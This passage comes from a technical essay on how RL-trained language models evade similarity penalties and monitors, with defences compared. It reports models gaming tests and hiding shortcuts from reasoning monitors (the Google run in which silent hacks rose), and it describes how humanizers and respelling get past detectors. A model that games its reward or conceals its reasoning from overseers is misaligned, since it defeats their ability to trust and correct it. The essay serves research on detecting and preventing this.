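BERTScore fell while the human rating rose slightly, so this policy learned wordings that scored as less similar without people seeing a loss of meaning. The rise is too small to mean much with 200 samples and two raters, and the fall in BERTScore is also modest. An untrained GPT-2, whose replies were mostly irrelevant, scored 0.268, so training lowered BERTScore about an eighth of the way to that level. However, the reward increased with similarity, and a policy penalized for similarity would have had reason to lower it further.

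### Raising a score and lowering it

Any similarity score can be split into the similarity that a careful reader would see, $h$, and the scorer's error, $e$:

$$s(y,b) = h(y,b) + e(y,b)$$

Training that raises $s$ favours texts with a large positive error, and training that lowers it favours texts with a large negative error. The hotel passage is of the first kind, with an $h$ near 0 and an $s$ near 0.87. A paraphrase that evades a penalty has to be of the second kind, with an $h$ near 1 and a low $s$, and finding the hotel passage doesn't prove that such a paraphrase exists. The hotel passage was also easier to find, because it didn't have to preserve anything, while an evasive summary has to keep the allegation and still be a good summary. Under a penalty, the hotel passage would be a bad choice because it scores close to every banned text.

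A scorer's weaknesses can depend on whether its score is used as a reward or a penalty. Recall resists padding when used as a penalty, but it encourages extra text when used as a reward. An average of token vectors has the opposite problem, since padding can lower the penalty. A remedy that works for a reward may also not work for a penalty. Adding a word-based metric kept the translation model close to its reference, but under a penalty, rewording lowers both the word-based and embedding scores. Training on reference texts could still help if the designer has examples of good summaries that omit the allegation.

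The translation results weaken the assumption that a policy trained against a penalty won't find the scorer's errors because it can't see inside the scorer. A dozen likely candidates per sentence and their scores were enough to expose BLEURT's fault.

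## Evidence from real training runs and deployed filters

In October 2026 Google described a case of evasion that nobody had designed as an experiment. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage with the figures:

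| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Hacking-related terms | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the model took silently | 11.2% → 36.4% |

The 61% is a fall in hacking terms, and the number of hacks that the model discussed openly may have fallen much less. If the total number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model would then have used less than half as many hacking terms for each hack it discussed. It may have discussed them more briefly or in milder words, and milder words would be a form of paraphrase.

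Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the first run, although the comparison covers only two runs. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking, because hacking also rose in the digit-table runs, which had no penalty on reasoning.

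### Why silence differs from paraphrase

An invented example shows how training can produce this result. A policy makes four attempts at a programming task. Two are honest and fail, so they earn 0. The other two use the same shortcut and pass, so they earn 1, but one of them mentions the shortcut in its reasoning and loses 0.5. Under GRPO, the advantages are −0.90 for each honest attempt, +0.30 for the open shortcut attempt and +1.51 for the silent one. The update reinforces both shortcut attempts, the silent one five times as strongly. Raising the penalty to 1.5 lowers the open attempt's advantage to −1.15, but the silent attempt's advantage is still positive, at +1.61.

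The policy can stop mentioning the shortcut without losing task reward, because the shortcut is in the solution and the reasoning only describes it. In the council summary, the words themselves make the allegation. A policy that omits the allegation does what the designers wanted, but it can keep the task reward only by expressing the allegation in other words. Learning to omit a shortcut from the reasoning should therefore be much easier than learning a paraphrase that scores low on similarity and still conveys the allegation.

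The remedies differ too. A better encoder would recognise more paraphrases of the allegation, but no encoder can detect a shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention, so the designer would have to inspect the solution instead.

Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes.

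### People rewording posts

Deployed filters give people a reason to reword text, and some people have had years to learn how. OpenWeb (2020), a company that hosts reader comments for publishers, studied what commenters did when a filter warned them. It used Perspective, the Google toxicity classifier mentioned earlier, to ask people to reconsider comments that might be offensive. The study covered 400,000 comments by 50,000 users from May to July 2020, and MarTech Series published these results:

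- 34% of the commenters who received a warning edited their comment.
- Of those who edited, 54% made the comment immediately permissible.
- 45% of those who edited removed or replaced the toxic part, and 8% reshaped the whole comment.

About a quarter of the people who edited their comments, or roughly one in twelve of everyone who received a warning, tried to get around the filter instead, for example by changing the spelling. Real revision was about twice as common. The shares who removed the toxic part or reshaped the comment add up to almost exactly the share whose comments became permissible, so many of the evasion attempts may have failed.

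This fits Wen and colleagues' run with only a classifier penalty, in which the policy mostly changed the content of its replies. A commenter who wants to insult someone loses something by being polite, but can often still make the same argument.

By January 2021 OpenWeb was using the warnings with 41 publishers, and 1.9 million comments triggered a warning that month. This time 33% of users edited their comment and 30% posted it unchanged. OpenWeb describes the share who posted unchanged comments as a 20% fall, so it must have been about 38% in the first study. OpenWeb, which offers the feature to publishers, took the results as a sign that users were learning. But they could have been learning to be polite or to respell words, and we can't tell which from the share who edited.

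Respelling is also common on TikTok. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022) compared searches for ordinary and disguised words. Searches for the Spanish words for rape and pornography returned nothing, while searches for "v1olaci0n" and "p0rnograf!a" led to content with more than 8 million views. The disguised words got past a real filter, but that filter blocked search terms, so the comparison doesn't show whether TikTok would have removed the same videos if their makers had used the ordinary spelling.

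Many people disguise words in posts that aren't forbidden. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes users who worry that the moderation system will suppress posts containing words such as "lesbian" or "dead". Some write "yt" for "white" or "shrek's" for "sex". They may also do this so that only certain users understand. A count of disguised words would therefore overstate how much banned content gets through.

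The need to be understood limits how heavily people can disguise their text. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested this with 700 examples of COVID-19 misinformation, disguised in seven ways and at five levels of intensity. Stronger disguises were harder to detect but also harder to understand, and S-shaped curves partly fitted the pattern. Evasion works best if detection drops at a milder level of disguise than understanding does, because text between the two levels passes the filter and still makes sense. The study used seven language models in place of human moderators and readers, so real readers could lose the meaning at quite different levels.

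A trained policy faces the same limit only if its task reward falls when readers can't understand the text. It is also less likely than a person to start respelling words, because the original model rarely writes anything like "v1olaci0n". It is more likely to start with a euphemism made of ordinary words.

### Commercial rewriting tools

Humanizers are tools that rewrite machine-written text to get it past AI-text detectors. They are closer to paraphrase evasion than respelled posts are, because they rephrase whole passages. Unlike many of the laboratory attacks, they also have to defeat commercial detectors in actual use.

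AI-text detectors are good at recognising undisguised AI text. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages that language models wrote from prompts of a few words, and none missed more than 0.7% of them.

Humanizers can change this completely. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, started with 642 published abstracts. For each one, the model Gemini 3 Flash wrote two polished versions and a new abstract based on the article. The researchers then put all of these through a humanizer called Undetectable AI. The table shows the share that each detector failed to flag at a threshold of 0.5:

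| Detector | Source abstracts | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 2013–2015 | 19.4% | 98.5% |
| Pangram | 2023–2025 | 13.5% | 96.6% |
| GPTZero | 2013–2015 | 44.2% | 96.0% |
| GPTZero | 2023–2025 | 38.4% | 96.1% |

The miss rates before humanizing are high mainly because the polished versions began as published abstracts. Pangram missed fewer than 3% of the abstracts that the model wrote from scratch, and GPTZero about 15%.

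The humanizer used fewer long words and fewer words from a standard academic vocabulary list. Texts with many such words tended to get higher detector scores, so this may be part of how the tool works. It also lengthened the texts from an average of 180 words to 229. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the texts kept their meaning, so the extra words could be padding or looser phrasing.

Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, did check some of the content. They used the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard, in which 11 commercial humanizers rewrote 33 machine-written texts and seven commercial detectors scored the results. A program compared the numbers, names and quoted passages in each source with those in the rewrite. Every tool changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the 20 texts that contained any. Four of the tools show how little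 this had to do with success against the detectors:

| Tool | Average estimate that a human wrote the text | Texts with an altered detail |
|---|---|---|
| WriteHuman | 0.96 | 65% |
| UndetectedGPT | 0.87 | 35% |
| HIX Bypass | 0.77 | 35% |
| Undetectable AI | 0.13 | 55% |

Across all 11 tools, those that evaded detectors better tended to keep fewer details, but the correlation of −0.46 could easily be due to chance.

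The share of altered texts overstates how unfaithful the tools were. Most of the losses were quoted passages that no longer matched word for word, and only 6 of these 15 passages were statements by named people. The rest were things like sample lines for asking for a promotion, which a writer can reword without making the text false. If only changes to numbers and names are counted, the tools altered between 11% and 58% of the texts.

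Even so, an embedding would probably miss many of the real errors, because a text with one wrong number is still about the same thing. *Decoupling Content and Expression* (2025) reports that commercial humanizers change a text's surface while its content features persist. That is compatible with the errors Wang, Zhu and Chen found if those features reflect the general content and not each detail. A court order against one allegation is about a detail, so a check on general content would be a poor way to tell whether a summary obeys it.

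Undetectable AI got more than 96% of texts past two detectors in one study but was the least successful of the 11 tools in the other. Karr and colleagues used academic abstracts and settings meant for academic articles, while the leaderboard used essays, blog posts, e-mails and news. The two studies also used different detectors and different measures of success. An evasion rate therefore applies to one tool on one kind of text against particular detectors, and is weak evidence about rewording in general.

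Wang, Zhu and Chen also tested an open humanizer with 12 billion parameters. Its prompt told it to keep every fact, and it kept at least 97% of the numbers and names in texts from US federal agencies. They used five detectors to compare human originals with deliberately stilted AI versions, and then with the humanized versions of those:

| Detector | AUC before humanizing | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
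| Jev | 0.943 | 0.864 |
| RADAR | 0.717 | 0.650 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.567 | 0.688 |
| Binoculars | 0.543 | 0.654 |
| RoBERTa | 0.435 | 0.661 |

For three of the detectors, humanizing made the text easier to tell from human writing. Jev, the general-purpose classifier that Lee and colleagues used to score harmful answers, did best, although it wasn't built for this task and was simply asked who had produced the text. But at its ordinary threshold, it also labelled 24% of the human originals as machine-written.

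False alarms matter for the other detectors too. Pangram says that several of its internal models detect humanized text almost perfectly, but that it doesn't release them because they flag more human-written text as AI. If so, humanizers succeed partly because the company limits false alarms. Setting the threshold for a similarity penalty involves the same trade-off.

### What is missing from these cases

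Filters and the people evading them keep adapting to each other. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested commercial detectors a year before Karr and colleagues did. According to The Decoder, they ranked Pangram first and found that GPTZero and Originality.ai were vulnerable to humanizers. By 2026 a humanizer could also defeat Pangram on abstracts. Humanizers may have improved between the two tests, but the tests used different texts, so the comparison is only suggestive. Unlike a commercial detector, which its vendor can update, a frozen encoder in a training run stays the same, which makes it an easier target over time.

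The reward is mostly unknown, because TikTok's users have to guess what its filter reacts to and the companies that sell humanizers don't publish how they built them. An outsider can see that a rewording passed but usually can't tell how much it lowered the score, or whether the original would have passed too. Google's run is better evidence in this respect because Google knew the penalty and had a comparable run without it.

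There is also no comparable group of TikTok users who write without a filter, so it is hard to tell how much the filter changes their language. Slang changes anyway, and some people would write "yt" on a platform with no moderation. Researchers can count failed attempts in a training log, but people observing TikTok see mostly the disguises that worked, because the filter has removed the others. This makes evasion look easier than it is.

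People who disguise a post know that they are evading a filter, and they usually decide what to say before looking for a spelling or phrase that will pass. Their success proves that such wordings exist. A policy can learn to use them without intending to evade anything if it happens to sample a rewording that scores better, because the update makes that rewording more common whatever led the policy to write it. So a designer who finds no plan to evade the penalty in the policy's reasoning has learned little about whether the policy is evading it.

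## Experiments that compare ways to prevent evasion

Researchers can compare remedies by training the same model several times on a task where it can cheat, with a different remedy each time. Most of these experiments use coding problems, maths or general preference ratings. Whether a remedy would also stop paraphrase evasion depends on how the remedy works.

### Penalising flagged answers or leaving them out

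One benchmark used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems. A test function checked each answer, but the model could replace that function with its own version. The untrained model tried this in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 training steps, 79% of its answers passed only the tests it had written.

The researchers then added a monitor that flagged cheating. In some runs a penalty cancelled the reward for passing the tests, while in others they excluded flagged answers from the update. They ran each combination three times.

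| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| Right 90% or 70% of the time | Less cheating, but worse code | More cheating, but better code |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0% cheating | One run learned to cheat |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge | Some protection, but worse code | Two runs learned to cheat, and worse code |

With a perfect monitor, penalties and screening both produced models that were slightly better at coding than models trained without the loophole. Imperfect monitors reduced coding performance because they also flagged honest answers. During training the judge was right only about half the time, although it caught 85–95% of the cheating. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than models trained with a penalty.

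The council example shows why penalties and screening create different incentives. Suppose a group contains a near-copy of the allegation that the scorer flags, a paraphrase that it misses, and a clean summary. Their task rewards are 1, 1 and 0.5. A penalty of 1 changes the rewards to 0, 1 and 0.5, which gives advantages of −1.22, +1.22 and 0. Screening removes the near-copy, leaving the paraphrase with an advantage of +1 and the clean summary with −1. Both methods reinforce the paraphrase, but only the penalty directly makes the near-copy less likely. Screening instead makes the clean summary less likely, because only the paraphrase is left for comparison.

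A penalty can also be too small. In the benchmark, an honest failure earned a reward of 0.5 for correct formatting, and passing the tests added 3. With a penalty of 3 and a monitor that caught 90% of cheating, the average cheating answer earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, which was still more than an honest failure earned. In one run, the model learned to cheat in this way. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.10.

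That calculation assumes the monitor's misses are random, as they were for the monitors with artificially reduced accuracy. An encoder gives the same wording the same score every time, so a paraphrase that scores below the threshold always avoids the penalty, however large it is. The benchmark's results for 90% and 70% accuracy therefore probably overstate how well a similarity penalty would work.

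The model showed some signs of learning to exploit the more realistic monitors. In the runs that ended in cheating, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end. In one of these runs, average answer length rose above 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long answers. This resembles padding, but the researchers saw it in too few runs to be sure of the cause.

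### Keeping the policy away from the scorer's errors

A stronger KL penalty is easy to try, but it can also prevent useful learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), it suppressed reward hacking but kept accuracy within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. It is also poorly suited to preventing paraphrase, because the original model may already assign paraphrases a high probability.

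Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, limited the reward itself. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares a reward model's score $r$ for an answer with its scores for $M$ answers from the original model:

$$R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An answer that scores the same as the references gets a reward of 0.5, one that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, and one that scores 6 points higher gets 0.998. The policy therefore gains almost no reward by raising the score further, into the range where Fu and colleagues saw quality collapse.

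They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and used DeepSeek-V3, which played no part in the reward, to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. DeepSeek-V3 chose the trained model's answers 75% of the time when training used PAR and 0.4% of the time when it used plain PPO. Rescaling rewards by their running minimum and maximum reached 71% but, unlike PAR, failed when training lasted twice as long. With GRPO, they saw no reward hacking even without PAR, and adding PAR helped only slightly.

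PAR offers little for a similarity penalty because cosine similarity is already bounded. An S-shaped penalty could make paraphrase evasion easier. For example, $\lambda\,\sigma(20(s - 0.8))$ rises steeply around a similarity of 0.8. This penalty would be $0.05\lambda$ for a loose paraphrase with a similarity of 0.65 and almost zero for a different summary with a similarity of 0.40. The graded penalty differs by $0.25\lambda$ between the two, about five times as much as the S-shaped penalty.

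Gradient regularisation steers training away from places where the reward changes sharply. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, maximise

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $\phi$ the policy's parameters, $\nabla J$ the gradient of the reward with respect to them, and $\gamma$ the strength of the regularisation. The idea is that a trick often works only in a very specific form, so its reward forms a narrow peak, while good answers stay good when they change slightly.

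In one test, a small language model judged answers to school maths problems. Without regularisation, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags, and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. A test on general instructions also favoured gradient regularisation, but GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the results, so this test was a weaker check on the true goal. Gradient regularisation adds little computation. In one set-up, it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while writing the answers took 7.4 seconds.

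Under a similarity penalty, this method should work best against odd tokens and other tricks that need an exact form. It may do little against paraphrase, because encoders give too low a similarity score to many rewordings that share few words with the original. A policy could then change its wording a lot and still get a low similarity score. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method might favour a wrong answer if the reward around it is flat.

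Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look at each answer separately. They estimate how much the last layer of the reward model would have to change before an answer moved from above its group's average reward to below it, or the reverse:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}$$

Here $A_j$ is the answer's reward minus the group average, $h_j$ is the reward model's internal vector for that answer, and $\bar h$ is the group's average vector. Answers with a small $\Delta_j$ get less weight in the update, or even a reversed weight.

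Ono and colleagues used a separate, larger reward model as their measure of true quality. After a 1-billion-parameter model was trained with their method to summarise Reddit posts, the larger model scored its summaries above human ones 60% of the time, compared with 21% after ordinary training. The method wasn't always the best, and it also collapsed when the KL penalty was very weak. Ono and colleagues also used the larger model to help choose the settings for every method, and a designer might not have such a model.

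The formula fits a similarity penalty well. If all embeddings have length 1, the cosine similarity to a banned text is a weighted sum of the entries in the output's embedding, with the banned text's embedding as the weights. $\Delta_j$ then measures how far the banned text's embedding would have to move before the output was at least as similar to it as average. A paraphrase that scores low only because of the banned sentence's exact wording should get little weight. Ono and colleagues tested only learned reward models, so this is a guess.

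### Penalising a direction in the model's activations

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used a signal from inside the policy. They wrote pairs of sentences about taking a shortcut or doing a task properly, mostly about gaming some measure, and none about coding. The average difference between the activations for the two sentences in 60 pairs gave them a "shortcut" direction. During training, they measured how far each answer's activations pointed that way and converted this into $z$, the number of standard deviations above the group's average. Answers with a positive $z$ had their reward reduced:

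$$r' = r\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big) \quad \text{if } z > 0$$

Answers below the average got no bonus, because a bonus could teach the policy to suppress the signal. With $\alpha = 2$, the value in the main experiments, every answer above the average loses its whole reward or more. (The paper describes taking the activations at the end of the prompt, which would be identical for all answers in a group, so it presumably means the end of the answer.)

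The task was again LeetCode, with permission to rewrite the tests. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini:

| Remedy | Cheating | Problems solved without access to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Removing the direction while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% |
| Subtracting a penalty based on $z$ | 64.8% | 4.2% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
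| Reducing the reward as above | 24.9% | 12.0% |

A model trained without access to the tests solved 15.2% of problems. Adding the remedy to that training lowered this only to 15.0%, so false alarms did little harm there.

A shortcut direction is less likely to reveal paraphrase than an obvious workaround such as rewriting a test function, because a policy can learn a low-scoring euphemism without anything in its activations that resembles gaming a measure. A designer could instead build a direction from sentences that do and don't make the forbidden allegation, in many wordings. This would test for the allegation's content, which the policy might represent more consistently than a separate encoder does. Wu and Tang didn't test such a direction, and a policy might learn to evade it.

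### Paying for low similarity only when the task succeeds

*Multi-Reward Hacking*, the source of the earlier proof that a policy drifts towards the easier of two added rewards, also proposes a defence called Trust-Anchored Gating. The method trains the model briefly on each reward alone and measures how far each run moves it from the original. The reward that moves the model least becomes the anchor, because exploiting a trick usually takes the model far from its normal writing. In every tested setting this procedure chose correctness. Each other reward $R_k$, with weight $\lambda_k$, then counts only when the anchor is satisfied:

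$$R = R_{\text{anchor}}\,\frac{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k R_k}{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

With correctness as the anchor and brevity as one extra reward with a weight of 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on maths problems:

| Reward | Solved within four attempts | Average length in tokens |
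|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness plus brevity, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| Correctness 0.9, brevity 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 58.1% | 175 |

Lowering the weight of brevity didn't help because GRPO magnifies small differences within a group. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, rewards of 0 and 0.1 give the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1.

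For the council summary, the anchor could be the task reward $r$, with low similarity as the extra reward:

$$R = r\,\frac{1 + \lambda(1 - s)}{1 + \lambda}$$

Off-topic text would earn nothing, so the model could not gain by drifting off topic to lower the penalty. But a paraphrase of the allegation is still a good summary. With the similarities and task rewards from the theoretical example (0.74 and 1 for the paraphrase, 0.40 and 0.5 for the different summary), the paraphrase earns more until $\lambda$ reaches 12.5. With a KL weight of 0.1, the optimal policy produces the paraphrase more often than the different summary at any $\lambda$, because the paraphrase was nine times as likely before training. The plain graded penalty favoured the different summary once $\lambda$ reached about 2.1.

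The designer could instead set the reward so that even a good summary gets no reward if it includes the allegation. This defence would be only as good as the check for the allegation, and a similarity threshold would still miss the paraphrase.

### Retraining and combining scorers

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared several repairs to the scorer in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained one model, the hacker, to find answers that a reward model overrated. In one version, they retrained the reward model on the hacker's answers. In another, they left the reward model unchanged and trained a small classifier, the auditor, to recognise such answers from the reward model's activations while the hacker tried to evade detection. Then, in ordinary training, they multiplied the reward for each answer by the auditor's estimate of how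 likely it was to be genuine.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. "Gives in" is the share of cases in which the model abandoned a correct answer because the user disagreed.

| Method | Gives in | Helpfulness | Cheats on code | Code solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
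| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining the reward model worked better than averaging, but the policy still cheated on almost a third of the code problems. Beigi and colleagues did the retraining before the final run, so the reward model couldn't adapt to anything the policy learned later.

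A designer could retrain an encoder on the policy's own paraphrases in the same way, once someone has labelled which low-scoring outputs still make the allegation. An auditor that reads the encoder's activations can find only the information they contain. Embedding the output and the banned text separately loses some of the information needed to compare their meanings, so an auditor that reads both texts together seems more promising. Beigi and colleagues did not test these methods on a similarity penalty, and each round of retraining might only push the policy towards vaguer wording.

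Averaging scorers helps only with errors that they don't share. If $n$ scorers have errors with the same variance $v$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the variance of the average error is

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, averaging four scorers reduces the variance to 62.5% of its original value, and adding more cannot reduce it below 50%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that averaging reduces reward hacking and shows how quickly the benefit grows.

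Experiments have been less encouraging. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on school maths and rewarded answers that a language model judged correct. Accuracy rose above 90% and later collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the trained model had learned stock phrases that made wrong answers sound certain. Averaging the judgments of four models from different families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. In tests by Ono and colleagues, combining three smaller reward models lowered the success rate on Reddit summaries from 21% to 6% for one model, but raised it from 27% to 38% for another on general instructions.

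Encoders from different families also share a bias towards matching words, so averaging their scores would probably leave much of that bias. Using the highest similarity from any encoder should catch more paraphrases, but it would also include every encoder's false alarms. The scores would first need a common scale.

A few reliable verdicts helped more than extra evaluators did. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it fell only slightly. This is possibly because their reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigned to "yes", which can penalize a wrong answer heavily when the evaluator has the correct one, and their version of GRPO didn't shrink that penalty by dividing by the standard deviation. A designer could similarly have people check a small share of the summaries for the allegation,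 but 1% might not work as well with ordinary GRPO.

### Checks during training

Before a run, the designer can write a test set of close paraphrases, loose paraphrases with few shared words, padded copies, denials and harmless summaries. The scorer's results on this set show which kinds of text it misses and how many false alarms a threshold would cause. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses a few smaller runs to predict when detectable reward hacking will take over. It then uses the predictions to choose an order of training tasks, which allowed 96.6% more training before hacking appeared. Applying this method to paraphrase evasion would require a check on meaning in the small runs, because without one there would be no detected cases to learn from.

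During the run, people should read a random sample of the outputs that the penalty has let through, since evasion shows up there. If 5% of those outputs still make the allegation, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. An entailment model and a language-model judge can check many more outputs, and the designer can plot their results next to the similarity score to see whether they diverge from it. These checks should stay out of the reward so that they remain independent of training. Repeatedly using them to pick the best version of the policy also makes them less independent.

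Measurements that take less work can show when to look more closely. If answers get longer, the model may be padding them, and if the same phrase appears in answers to many prompts, it may be a trick that works regardless of the prompt. Ackermann and colleagues found that the size of the gradient rose as their policy began to exploit errors in its judge. A fluent paraphrase might not produce any of these signs.

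*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests stopping when the reward keeps rising but the policy's win rate against the original model hasn't improved for 200 steps. It then recommends returning to the last clean version, adding the discovered trick to the scorer's training data and doubling the weight of the KL penalty. These are rules of thumb, and doubling the KL weight could backfire here. In the theoretical example, increasing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the $\lambda$ at which the different summary overtakes the paraphrase from about 2.1 to 2.8. At $\lambda = 2.5$, that change would turn a policy that mostly drops the allegation into one that mostly rewords it.
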